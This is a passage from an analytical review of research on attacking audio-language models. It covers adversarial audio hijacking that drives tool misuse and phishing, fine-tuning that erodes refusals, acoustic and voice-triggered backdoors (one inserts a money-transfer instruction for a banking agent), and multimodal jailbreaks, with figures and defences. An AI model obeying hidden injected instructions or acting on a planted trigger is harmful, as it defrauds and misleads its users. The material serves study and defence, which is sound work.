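- taking on a different persona
- using tools without permission

For the first five, they tested each altered recording with 100 requests that they hadn't used to compute it. Three language models judged whether the behaviour the attacker intended occurred. The average success rate was between 84 and 94 per cent, depending on the behaviour. The models sometimes recovered after writing the attacker's text. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, for example, tended to correct a false statement later in the conversation.

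The attacks worked much less often on SpeechGPT, which has 1,000 audio tokens, than on the other 12 models. SpeechGPT wrote the attacker's text in 23 to 57 per cent of trials and showed the behaviour the attacker intended in 15 to 42 per cent, while the others averaged above 90 per cent.

They could test tool misuse on only three models. To succeed, the model had to call the tool, write the command in valid form and fill in the right details, so the success rate is a product of three proportions:

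$$P_{\text{call}}\times P_{\text{valid}}\times P_{\text{correct}} .$$

The table gives the results in per cent. Ranges cover two ways of phrasing the target.

| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100 | 91–92 | 91–96 |
| Download a file | 86–100 | 78–83 | 89–95 |
| Read the calendar and email it | 95 | 83 | 59 |

Voxtral-Mini's 59 per cent is 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96, so nearly all of the shortfall from 100 per cent came from the first factor. The model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

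The paper's headline range of 79 to 96 per cent comes from averaging the results for the three models in this table, which gives 79 per cent for the calendar task and 96 per cent for the easier version of the web search. The range is often quoted alongside the figure of 13 models, but only these three were used to calculate it.

Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94 per cent of the spoken questions in tests by Hou and colleagues, but AudioHijack made it misuse tools at least 78 per cent of the time. A model that has learned to disregard other voices is evidently still vulnerable to a computed change to the sound, which does not have to be recognisable as an instruction.

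The 13,000 trials for the first five behaviours also used only 130 altered recordings, one for each of the ten target replies per model, with 100 requests tried on each recording. The trials are good evidence that a recording works with many requests, but weaker evidence that any recording is equally easy to alter.

The attack succeeded less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, its success rate fell from 97 per cent in a one-minute recording to 58 per cent in a ten-minute one. Doubling the length of the altered part raised the rate to 89 per cent, so a long meeting or podcast offers only limited protection. The success rate also fell when the model's word choice was more random, and it fell fastest for tool misuse, because one wrong character can make a command fail.

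### From open models to paid services

Chen and colleagues next sent altered recordings to three commercial services. Two of them, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, have open versions, which the researchers used to compute the attack. The third, Voxtral-Small, is larger than Voxtral-Mini and has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The researchers defined the tools themselves, without knowing how the services presented tools to the model internally. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

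| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refusing | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Stating something false | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Giving a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Changing persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misusing tools | 58 | 65 | 41 |

These rates probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. For each misbehaviour, the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on the open version, whereas a real attacker can't choose the victim's request. If none of the discarded trials would have worked on the services, the rates for tool misuse on the first two would be roughly 50 and 56 per cent. Even those rates would be a serious problem for a company that lets such a model send email.

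The Voxtral-Small column is some of the best evidence that a shared encoder helps an attack transfer, but it isn't conclusive, because both Voxtral models come from one company and may share much of their training, and there was no comparison with a model that had a different encoder. Attacks with precise targets, such as a link, suffered most, since a few changed words break a link but leave a persona intact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that transfer between model families remains poor, so their results offer little guidance about closed services such as GPT-Live.

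The researchers reported the weaknesses to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, according to the news site Futurism. Microsoft welcomed the research but said that the tests involved "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". The company said that in practice developers build models into applications and can add further protections, for which it offers tools and guidance.

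The study didn't test a finished product, as Microsoft says, but Microsoft's answer leaves protection to application developers. The simplest measures that Chen and colleagues tried, such as warning the model about injected instructions, did little against AudioHijack.

### Would the victim notice?

Chen and colleagues call their changes to the audio imperceptible, but they did no listening test and state that their experiments involved no human subjects. Their evidence is software measurements, plots of the sound and samples that they put online. Futurism went slightly further than the paper, describing the altered audio as completely undetectable to the human ear and imagining a YouTube video or podcast in the background taking over a smart speaker.

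The measurements look good. The signal-to-noise ratio for speech was 29.3 decibels, compared with 22.2 for the better of two methods that add noise. A software estimate of perceived speech quality, which has a maximum of about 4.5, rose from 2.23 to 3.16.

However, Chen and colleagues compared the recordings with added noise to the clean original, but compared AudioHijack's output to a version of the original that already had echo. They consider this fair because AudioHijack's output was meant to sound like a natural recording made in a room. The 29.3 decibels therefore leave out the echo itself. If the echo had a third of the speech's amplitude, for example, the ratio measured against the clean original would be only about 9.5 decibels, however closely the altered recording matched the echoing version.

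The attack could well go unnoticed, because a victim who has never heard the original recording may not find a slight echo suspicious. But the echo can be heard, so calling the attack "inaudible" is inaccurate. The echo pattern also changes from one moment to the next, unlike that of a real room, and only a listening test could show whether people find that odd.

The smart-speaker scenario goes further beyond the evidence. Chen and colleagues sent files directly to the models and didn't play them through a loudspeaker or test any device. In a living room, the sound would pick up a second set of echoes that the attacker hadn't planned for. Liu and colleagues came closer when they tested a Doubao phone, but they used a different kind of attack. Futurism's mention of bank accounts and private photos is speculative too, since the four tools in the study searched the web, downloaded files, listed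 calendar entries and sent email.

Meng Chen told IEEE Spectrum that computing the attack takes just half an hour. The paper reports 32 minutes for a one-minute recording on Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, with two professional graphics cards, and 107 minutes for a ten-minute recording. That is little computing time for an attacker who can reuse the result.

All of these attacks are demonstrations by researchers. They don't show whether anyone has used hidden audio instructions against a real user.

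### What tool access adds

A hijacked assistant without tools can mislead or annoy its user, who may notice that the reply makes no sense. If the assistant has tools, it may act before the user reads anything, for example by sending an email. The damage then depends on what the assistant can access and whether it can carry out several steps in the right order.

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants on such tasks with more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Some requests needed one tool, and others needed a chain of tool calls, each depending on the one before. For example, an assistant might have to find the user's location before booking a cab, or fetch the contents of a basket before ordering food. The researchers built 21 tools for these chains, covering cab booking, food ordering and payments.

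The best system, a cascade, filled in the details of tool calls correctly 60.6 per cent of the time on average in English. The end-to-end models did worse, especially in the Indian languages. All the systems struggled with chains of dependent steps, so an attacker who wanted a long chain of actions would have faced the same unreliability as an honest user. This is weak protection, because developers are working hard to make assistants more reliable, and one that can book and pay without mistakes can also do so for an attacker. Frequent errors may even help hide an attack, since a user who is used to odd bookings is less likely to suspect one.

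VoiceAgentBench also includes 736 requests for harmful tool use, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Jain and colleagues report that all models struggled with these too. The requests came from the user, so the result concerns misuse rather than prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues studied a case closer to injection, comparing harmful instructions from the user with harmful instructions in a tool's output, such as text the assistant had fetched. Models refused much less often when the instruction came from the tool. Assistants that fetch recordings by themselves would be similarly exposed, and because nobody would be listening, the attacker could speak the command without disguising it.

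## What training can undo or plant

An altered recording can only exploit weaknesses a model already has, but training can create new ones. This sometimes happens by accident, when a developer trains a model further on harmless recordings and it stops refusing harmful requests. Someone with access to the training can also deliberately plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the model receives a chosen trigger, such as a particular sound or voice.

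### Harmless recordings that weaken refusal

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a specific task. Researchers already knew that this can weaken a text model's refusals even when every example is harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested whether the same happens in audio models. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, mainly on 6,083 spoken factual questions. Then they played each model 520 plainly harmful requests, nearly all of which it had handled safely before fine-tuning.

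Developers usually freeze the audio encoder while fine-tuning the language model, so a recording produces exactly the same vectors before and after. If the model starts to answer harmful requests, the cause must be a change in how the language model responds to those vectors. The cause is harder to isolate in a text model, where the same network interprets the request and decides whether to refuse it. Audio systems separate these two jobs only partly, though, because the language model also does some of the interpreting.

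Roh and colleagues suspected that harmless recordings do more damage if they resemble harmful requests. They turned each recording into a vector and measured how much its direction differed from that of the nearest harmful request, using the formula from Ziv and colleagues' encoder attack.

Which recordings count as close depends on the model that produces the vectors. To compare meaning, the researchers transcribed the recordings and used a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. To compare sound, they used WavLM, a speech encoder whose vectors reflect the speaker's voice, intonation and recording conditions. Whisper's encoder captures both meaning and sound. The table shows the percentage of the 520 requests that got harmful answers after fine-tuning on a quarter of the recordings, chosen at random or by closeness.

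| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Closest in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 | 34.62 | 33.08 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 20.19 | 2.88 | 21.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 9.42 | 23.46 | 30.09 |

Kimi-Audio's rise to 87.12 per cent came from the choice of recordings rather than the amount of training, since a random sample of the same size left it at 5.38 per cent. The most damaging choice varied by model.

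Roh and colleagues attribute this to what each architecture passes to its language model. Part of Kimi-Audio's input is discrete audio tokens that mainly carry the content of speech, so closeness in meaning matters most. Audio Flamingo 3's adapter compresses the encoder's output and seems to lose the vocal detail that WavLM measures. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on Whisper's vectors largely intact, so closeness in sound still matters. They call closeness in sound the most damaging kind for Qwen2.5-Omni, although the mixture did more harm in this comparison.

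The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on three models that differ in other ways. Kimi-Audio's training used a learning rate ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3 and five passes through the data instead of three. These differences might explain why it lost the most safety overall, though not why different recordings affected it so differently.

Fine-tuning can raise the rate to 87.12 per cent, but a developer should not expect a result that high. On a second set of 939 harmful requests, the same fine-tuned model's rate rose only from 14.16 to 26.30 per cent. Chance may also play a large part, since Roh and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs. After fine-tuning on random samples of half and three quarters of the data, Kimi-Audio's rate was 2.88 and 32.69 per cent respectively. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the recordings that had raised the rate most,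 the rate after fine-tuning was only 0.96 per cent.

A developer couldn't find the risky recordings by looking for suspicious topics. By Whisper's measure, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was closest to a request for hacking instructions. Some of this closeness may only reflect similar voices, because one speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

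To see what had changed inside the models, Roh and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at each layer. They took the average activations for requests the original model had refused and subtracted the average for those it had answered. They then measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations extended along that direction.

In one late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, this refusal signal fell from about 186 to 34 after fine-tuning on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning, and to 8 after fine-tuning on the closest three quarters. Harmful answers rose from 7.69 per cent to 20.19 and then 32.12 per cent. The signal also fell sharply in Qwen2.5-Omni, but its direction is poorly estimated because the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, which left a single example on one side of the comparison.

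Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Their evidence for recognition is indirect, because they didn't ask the models to label requests as harmful or harmless. The encoder's output is unchanged, and scores on a spoken reasoning test moved by only −5.3 to +0.7 percentage points. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests also restored refusal, which would be difficult if the models could no longer identify such requests. But the researchers didn't report how often the models refused benign requests with the instruction in place, so a model that refused everything would have passed their test.

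As a control, they fine-tuned two of the models on written transcripts of the same recordings. They left out Kimi-Audio because its public training software requires audio. With the quarter closest in meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's rate fell to 2.12 per cent after training on text but rose to 20.19 per cent after training on audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on text (16.35 per cent) than after training on audio (9.42 per cent). Fine-tuning on audio is therefore not always more dangerous than fine-tuning on text, but a test on transcripts alone would have missed the damage to Audio Flamingo 3.

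### Two remedies

One remedy is to fine-tune on the recordings farthest from harmful requests. This kept Audio Flamingo 3's rate between 1.35 and 5.96 per cent, below its starting rate. With Kimi-Audio, it worked reliably only when the researchers measured distance by meaning. When they chose the half of the recordings farthest in sound, the rate rose to 21.54 per cent. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe on the main set of requests however they selected the recordings, with rates of 1.73 to 10.77 per cent. Discarding recordings could also remove examples the developer needs. Roh and colleagues tested the general abilities of three fine-tuned models, but none had been trained on the distant recordings.

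The other remedy is the written safety instruction, which the developer adds to every conversation. It reduced harmful answers to the main set from 65.58 per cent to zero for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42 to zero for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.09 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The Kimi-Audio version in this test had been trained on multiple-choice questions and wasn't the one that reached 87.12 per cent. On the second set, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni still gave harmful answers about 6 per cent of the time with the instruction. The instruction is easy to add, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out. These tests also did not include jailbreaks.

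The type of training example also affects how often a model gives harmful answers. When Roh and colleagues trained models on examples that include reasoning before the answer, harmful answers to the main set rose by less than one percentage point. In one case, the model began to comply with a request but corrected itself while reasoning. They tested this with only two models and one dataset.

### Tying behaviour to a sound

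To plant a backdoor, an attacker mixes two kinds of training example. Clean examples pair ordinary recordings with correct answers, and poisoned examples pair recordings containing the trigger with the attacker's answers. Training then minimises the total error on both:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\ell\big(M(x),y\big)+\sum_{(x,y')\in P}\ell\big(M(x\oplus t),y'\big) .$$

*C* is the clean set, *P* is the poisoned set, *x* ⊕ *t* is a recording with the trigger added, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the example. If the trigger is the only consistent difference between the two sets, the model can do well on both only by learning to react to it. The trigger can be any property of the sound that the encoder passes on, not just a word.

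In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested five acoustic triggers on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They trained the models to refuse spoken harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They added the trigger to 5 per cent of the training examples in their safety dataset, which was at most 100 recordings, since the whole dataset has 2,000 entries. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that the models answered, averaged over the three models. The last column shows the result after a voice detector had removed non-speech sounds.

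| Trigger | No defence | After the voice detector |
|---|---|---|
| Changed speed | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Emotional voice | 100.0 | 76.3 |
| Background noise | 88.7 | 1.3 |
| Accent | 51.1 | 41.7 |
| Changed volume | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Models trained with the speed, emotion or noise trigger still refused at least 99 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong. Volume hardly worked as a trigger, which Lin and colleagues attribute to encoders being less sensitive to it. The accent trigger was less selective than the table suggests. On another set of requests, the models answered 53 per cent when the speaker had the chosen accent, but also failed to refuse about 45 per cent when the speaker did not.

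With emotion as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on all three models when only 3 per cent of the training examples were poisoned.

To see how detectable the attack was, Lin and colleagues compared the training error of poisoned and clean models over time. The curves were very similar, so someone who watched only the error would probably miss the attack. This is a weak test of stealth because a person who checked the poisoned examples would see harmful requests paired with compliant answers. However, developers rarely read every example in a large dataset.

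Automatic filters may not be much better at catching poisoned examples. Some depend on those examples forming a separate group in the model's internal space. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) found that examples in a speech model trained on several tasks grouped mainly by task, such as recognising the speaker's gender, and that poisoned ones did not separate directly from clean ones.

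Removing a backdoor can also damage the model. Lin and colleagues blended the weights of poisoned models with those of clean models. In Qwen2-Audio, this eliminated the emotion and noise backdoors, but the speed trigger still worked 65 per cent of the time. After blending, Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers and correctly refused at most 22 per cent of harmful requests.

### One person's voice as the trigger

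All of these triggers require someone to change the sound or speak in a particular way. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by using one person's natural voice as the trigger. Once an attacker has tampered with the model's training, the victim can set off the attack by saying anything, and the attacker doesn't need to be present.

The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, which makes the speaker's identity more prominent in its internal vectors. The attacker then trains it to produce the chosen behaviour when it hears one particular voice, and includes examples from other speakers so that it treats everyone else normally. In the main experiment, Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in her voice. They tested the trained model on real recordings from other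 sessions.

In the simplest attack, the model replaces whatever the target says with a fixed phrase. This worked on 90.2 per cent of Dench's recordings with Whisper-medium and 97.0 per cent with Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia. In a set of other speakers' recordings, Whisper-medium triggered falsely on 1.7 per cent and Parakeet on none. With four other actors as targets, the attack's success rate on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9 to 67.7 per cent.

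Audio-language models were harder to attack with those four voices, with average success rates of 18 to 32 per cent depending on the model. In some models, other voices were also more likely to trigger the backdoor. On one general speech test, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model wrote the attacker's phrase for 26 per cent of recordings by other people, which would quickly expose the backdoor.

Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing "not". This succeeded on 35.0 per cent of the recordings where such a change was possible, compared with 12.6 per cent without the first phase. Reversing the meaning is harder than writing a fixed phrase because the right change depends on what the person says.

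The most serious attack adds an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars to the end of the transcript. The transcript then goes to a software agent with access to a simulated bank. The probability of a transfer is

$$P_{\text{transfer}}=P_{\text{inserted}}\times P_{\text{obeyed}} .$$

Whisper-medium inserted the instruction into 93.2 per cent of the target's transcripts and 1.7 per cent of other people's. The share of altered transcripts that led to a transfer ranged from 47.9 per cent with Claude Haiku as the agent to 82.3 per cent with Claude Opus. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 45 to 77 per cent of the target's recordings would cause a transfer. The abstract's figures differ somewhat from these detailed results, at 96.9 per cent for insertion and up to 87.5 per cent for agents following the instruction.

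The agent has little reason to refuse, since the instruction appears to come from its user. The transcript doesn't reveal the trigger, but it contains the false instruction, so a user who had to read and confirm each payment could stop the transfer. Altered negations would be easier to overlook.

The backdoor still had a success rate of 81.4 per cent with background noise and 83.5 per cent with moderate echo. Over a simulated telephone line, the rate fell to 53.2 per cent and varied widely between training runs. Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription helped against the attack until the researchers included disguised recordings in the backdoor training. The attack then worked on 52.6 to 99.1 per cent of disguised recordings.

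### What someone who downloads an encoder can check

A developer who builds on a public encoder and freezes it may leave a backdoor in place. Fortier and colleagues tested this by putting a poisoned encoder in a speech model and training the other parts on clean data. The trigger still made the model report the wrong emotion 63.5 per cent of the time, but never made it produce the attacker's chosen transcript. An encoder can probably pass on a false signal of anger more easily than a whole sentence that the language model was never trained to write.

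A clean encoder isn't enough to prevent the attack either. When Fortier and colleagues kept the encoder clean but trained the other parts on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 91.0 per cent of the time on both tasks.

A downloader can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the original developer published. If they match, nobody has altered the file since its release, provided the published checksum is genuine. This check doesn't show whether the original training was clean, and it doesn't help with a modified encoder that another developer has released under their own name.

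Accuracy tests can't rule out a backdoor. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) altered HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder, so that an everyday sound such as a siren makes its output nearly useless. After ordinary fine-tuning for speech recognition, the original and altered versions both got 11.4 per cent of words wrong on clean recordings. With the siren, the error rate was 14.4 per cent for the original and 98.4 per cent for the altered version. The attack also worked through loudspeakers. It can only disrupt a system, not make it produce a chosen sentence.

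Some backdoors do reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary speech tasks. The altered HuBERT identified 76.9 per cent of speakers correctly, compared with 81.9 per cent for the original, and the fixed-phrase backdoor roughly doubled Whisper-medium's word errors on one general speech test. But only someone who has the original model's scores can see these differences, and a developer could easily blame them on fine-tuning for a different purpose.

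Testing for particular triggers is more useful when there is an obvious target. A company could play recordings of its executives to a downloaded recogniser and compare the transcripts with those from an unrelated one. If each recording of a person had an independent 50 per cent chance of activating a backdoor, ten recordings would have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>). No such test can cover every voice and sound. Yun and colleagues also made a backdoor that needed two sounds in a set order and stayed inactive when they played either sound alone or reversed the order.

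Attempts to remove the backdoor without harming the encoder had little success. Deleting 60 per cent of the neurons, starting with the most suspicious, reduced the word error rate under attack from 98.4 to 37.3 per cent but doubled the rate on clean recordings. Discarding part of the input didn't help.

Further training on trusted recordings works better, though not always. It cut the success rate of the voice-triggered backdoor in Whisper-medium to at most 2.3 per cent for the two voices tested. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model, training on one such dataset lowered the average success rate only from about 46 to 32 per cent. In speech recognition, the only task they tested, Yun and colleagues needed at least 80 hours of transcribed speech and about 13 times the usual amount of training to bring the word error rate under attack below 20 per cent.

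If the download is a complete audio-language model, this cleaning could weaken its refusals. Roh and colleagues found that training on harmless recordings can have that effect. A developer who tries it should retest the model with harmful requests, both spoken and typed, before deploying it.

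## Attacks across several input channels at once

A model can refuse harmful requests in tests that alter only the text or only the audio, yet still answer them when an attacker alters both. "Omni" models such as Qwen2.5-Omni also accept images and video, which gives attackers more channels to use.

### Why separate tests can miss a joint attack

Let *T* be the set of changes an attacker can make to the text, and *A* the set of changes they can make to the audio. Both sets include making no change, written as 0. If *h*(*t*, *a*) measures how close the model comes to a harmful answer, then

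$$\max_{t\in T,\;a\in A} h(t,a)\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\max_{t\in T}h(t,0),\;\max_{a\in A}h(0,a)\Big\} .$$

An attacker who controls two input channels can still use only one of them, so every single-channel attack remains available. The worst case is therefore at least as bad as when the attacker controls only one channel.

Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above zero, and its score for some request is 1. The best change to the text lowers the score by 0.6, and so does the best change to the audio. Either change alone leaves the score at 0.4, so the model still refuses. Both together lower it by 1.2, to −0.2, and the model answers. This model would rightly pass separate tests of text attacks and audio attacks.

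The example assumes that the two effects add together. They could also interfere, for instance if the altered sound drew attention away from the altered text. If interference reduced the total by *c* × 0.6 × 0.6, the joint attack would succeed for *c* up to about 0.55 and fail above that. The inequality doesn't show which case applies to real models, so researchers have to measure it.

### Text and audio computed together

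Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, built a jailbreak that optimizes text and audio jointly. The user types a harmful request and attaches an unrelated recording. The attack adds a string of tokens to the request and a small change to the recording, and searches for the pair that makes a cooperative answer most likely. It alternates between Greedy Coordinate Gradient for the text and ordinary gradient steps for the audio, so it chooses each new string with the altered recording in place.

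The researchers computed each pair using eight harmful requests, tested it on 480 others, and ran the experiment with five random seeds. They attacked Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and a small version of Gemma-3n, and used the guard model Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. For comparison, they computed a string to use without sound and an altered recording to use without a string.

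With the 16-token string alone, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 90.9 per cent of requests and Qwen2.5-Omni to 59 per cent. Altered audio alone was consistently less effective. Combining the two raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to 79 per cent in the best configuration. Gemma-3n gave harmful answers to only 3.0 per cent of requests, even with a string four times as long. Adding a computed change to a piece of music made the string far more effective against Gemma-3n, but the joint search for a string and an audio change had little success when it started from an audiobook or a telephone conversation.

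Krishnan and colleagues report that attacks across several channels succeed 1.5 to 20 times as often as single-channel attacks. These ratios depend heavily on the single-channel rate. Qwen2-Audio's 90.9 per cent can't rise by a factor of more than 1.1, and a twentyfold increase is possible only from 5 per cent or less. The largest ratios therefore come from cases where single-channel attacks rarely succeeded, which is also where testing each channel separately would have been most reassuring.

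A joint attack might succeed more often simply because it offers two chances. That could at most double the better of the two success rates, because an attacker who tried the changes separately would succeed on no more than the sum of their rates. Any larger gain means the changes work together on the same request, as in the refusal score example. The combined effect was clearest for strings of intermediate length.

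The joint search is slow because it has to process the recording again for every candidate string. A faster version first finds the string without any audio, then computes the audio change with the string fixed. It took between a sixth and a quarter of the computing time, and its success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average. In some cases it did better than the joint search, such as by 20 points on Gemma-3n with telephone speech. The joint search could in principle have found the same combinations of string and audio change, so it evidently misses some of the strongest attacks. The measured success rates are therefore a lower limit on how vulnerable these models are.

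Krishnan and colleagues also examined the activations of the attacked models. In weaker configurations, altered audio alone moved the activations further from normal than the string alone did, although it was the less effective attack. This fits the earlier point that a shift's direction matters more than its size. A simple classifier using two numbers could identify, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether an input contained the string, the altered audio, both or neither. The researchers infer that text and audio exploit partly independent weaknesses. That may be right, but the string and the sound were identical in every example that used them, so a classifier could probably have separated the groups even if neither change affected refusal. The activations did not clearly separate successful joint attacks from failed ones.

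All of this requires the model's weights. The four models are small and open, and the researchers chose them partly because gradients can pass through their audio processing. Transfer to commercial models is doubtful. In early trials, adding random noise to a text jailbreak made it more effective against Qwen2-Audio, but adding noise or silence had no effect on Gemini. The researchers limited the audio change to a twentieth of what Ziv and colleagues allowed in their encoder attack, so it was probably faint, although nobody ran a listening test.

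### One corrupted channel among intact ones

Some attackers control only the sound, such as the soundtrack of a video that someone else will ask a model about. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can rely on the intact video and the typed question when the audio is corrupted. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The attacks weren't meant to jailbreak the model or produce a particular output.

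Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, an open model that takes video, sound and text. They computed a ten-second change to the audio, repeated it for the length of each soundtrack, and used the same change for every video. They tried six goals, each aimed at a different stage between the audio encoder and the answer, and then all six together. They computed all the changes on general videos and tested them on other general videos and on musical performances. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each attack overturned.

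| What the change was meant to do | General videos | Music videos | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the right answer less likely | 10.3 | 10.7 | −11.48 |
| Alter the encoder's vectors | 89.1 | 12.9 | −1.77 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7 | 7.9 | −1.02 |
| Increase attention to the audio | 56.2 | 9.8 | 0.33 |
| Scramble the attention pattern | 17.2 | 9.8 | 0.05 |
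| Alter the activations in every layer | 15.1 | 10.3 | 0.56 |
| All six | 96.0 | 13.8 | −6.23 |

One corrupted channel can outweigh two clean ones because the model doesn't limit how much each channel contributes when it combines them. Suppose the video adds 2 to the score of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and the clean audio adds 1. If an attacker changes the audio's contribution to −4, the total falls from 3 to −2 and the model gives the wrong answer, even though the video still supports the right one. The encoder attack changes what the audio vectors represent, while the attention attack makes the model give them more weight and the video and question less.

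The loudest attack made a change with about 14 times the power of the original sound, and it badly disrupted Whisper's transcripts in a separate speech test. Yet VideoLLaMA2 kept about 90 per cent of its correct answers under this attack, so the video and the question must have been enough for most of them. The encoder attack was much quieter but overturned 89.1 per cent of the correct answers. This suggests that it did more than remove useful sound. It probably fed the model misleading information that outweighed the video.

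The combined attack reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 95.6 to 3.9 per cent. Guessing would have scored higher, which suggests the attack steered the model towards wrong answers, although some of its outputs may not have been valid choices. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so an application that accepted only confident answers would have let many of the errors through.

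In the combined attack, the change had about four times the power of the soundtrack (a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 decibels), although Hussain and colleagues say that attacks can succeed with little audible distortion. Among the attacks whose change was weaker than the soundtrack, the best overturned 56.2 per cent of the correct answers, but its change was still almost as strong as the soundtrack. The claim of low distortion also relies on a measure designed for comparing pictures, which the researchers applied to spectrograms.

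Some attacks targeted only particular layers of the language model. Attacks on the model's attention to the audio worked best in the first ten layers, where they overturned 39.8 per cent of answers. Attacks on its attention to the video worked best in the middle layers, where they overturned 27.9 per cent. Attacks on the last ten layers overturned less than 3 per cent, possibly because the model has already combined the channels by then.

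### Why the corrupted sound transferred poorly

Even on the same model, the change often failed on music videos, where the kind of sound was different. Likewise, an encoder attack computed on music videos overturned 89.1 per cent of answers about music but only 2.3 per cent of answers about general videos. The changes seem to depend on the sounds they are mixed with as well as on the encoder.

Differences between encoders also make it harder to transfer an attack from one model to another. VideoLLaMA2 uses BEATs, while Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni use encoders similar to Whisper. The change computed for VideoLLaMA2's encoder reduced the cosine similarity between its vectors for clean and altered audio to 0.50, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The same change left the similarity at 0.62 or higher on every other encoder tested. Even the attack computed for Qwen3-Omni's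 own encoder had little effect on it, leaving the similarity at 0.93.

The evidence on transfer between complete models is weaker, because Hussain and colleagues tested it only with the least effective of their attack goals for general videos, which was to make the right answer less likely. That attack overturned 10.3 per cent of answers on VideoLLaMA2, 4.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6 per cent on Qwen3-Omni. An attack computed on Qwen3-Omni overturned 4.4 per cent of that model's answers and 3.8 per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni's, so most of its small effect transferred between related models. It is still unknown whether the strong encoder attack would also transfer between them.

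These figures come from the preprint. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 adds a fourth model and simulated room echo, and reports that the attacks remain effective with the echo.

### Does closer alignment help text jailbreaks work in speech?

Developers train a model to represent a spoken sentence much as it represents the same sentence in writing. Researchers call this modality alignment, which is separate from aligning a model with human values. Modality alignment lets a model use the knowledge and skills it learned from text when it processes speech. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that this alignment also lets jailbreaks carry over from text to speech.

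Their argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Take a set of jailbreaks in typed and spoken form, and let *P*<sub>text</sub> and *P*<sub>audio</sub> be the distributions of the internal representations they produce. If the divergence of *P*<sub>audio</sub> from *P*<sub>text</sub> is at most δ, and the model's answer depends only on these representations, then

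$$\big|\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{audio})-\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text})\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\delta/2} .$$

With a δ of 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.10. If the typed jailbreaks worked 80 per cent of the time, the spoken ones would work at least 70 per cent of the time. Once δ reaches 2, the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. A cascade with a perfect recogniser has a δ of zero, so the two probabilities are equal.

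To test the idea, Chen, Yu and colleagues had a synthetic voice read three kinds of text jailbreak to five models. One uses persuasion, another uses strategies that a language model discovers by trial and error, and the third disguises the request as a different task, such as completing code. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 1, first for the typed versions and then for the spoken ones.

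| Model | Persuasion | Discovered strategies | Disguised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.88, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.88, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.36 |
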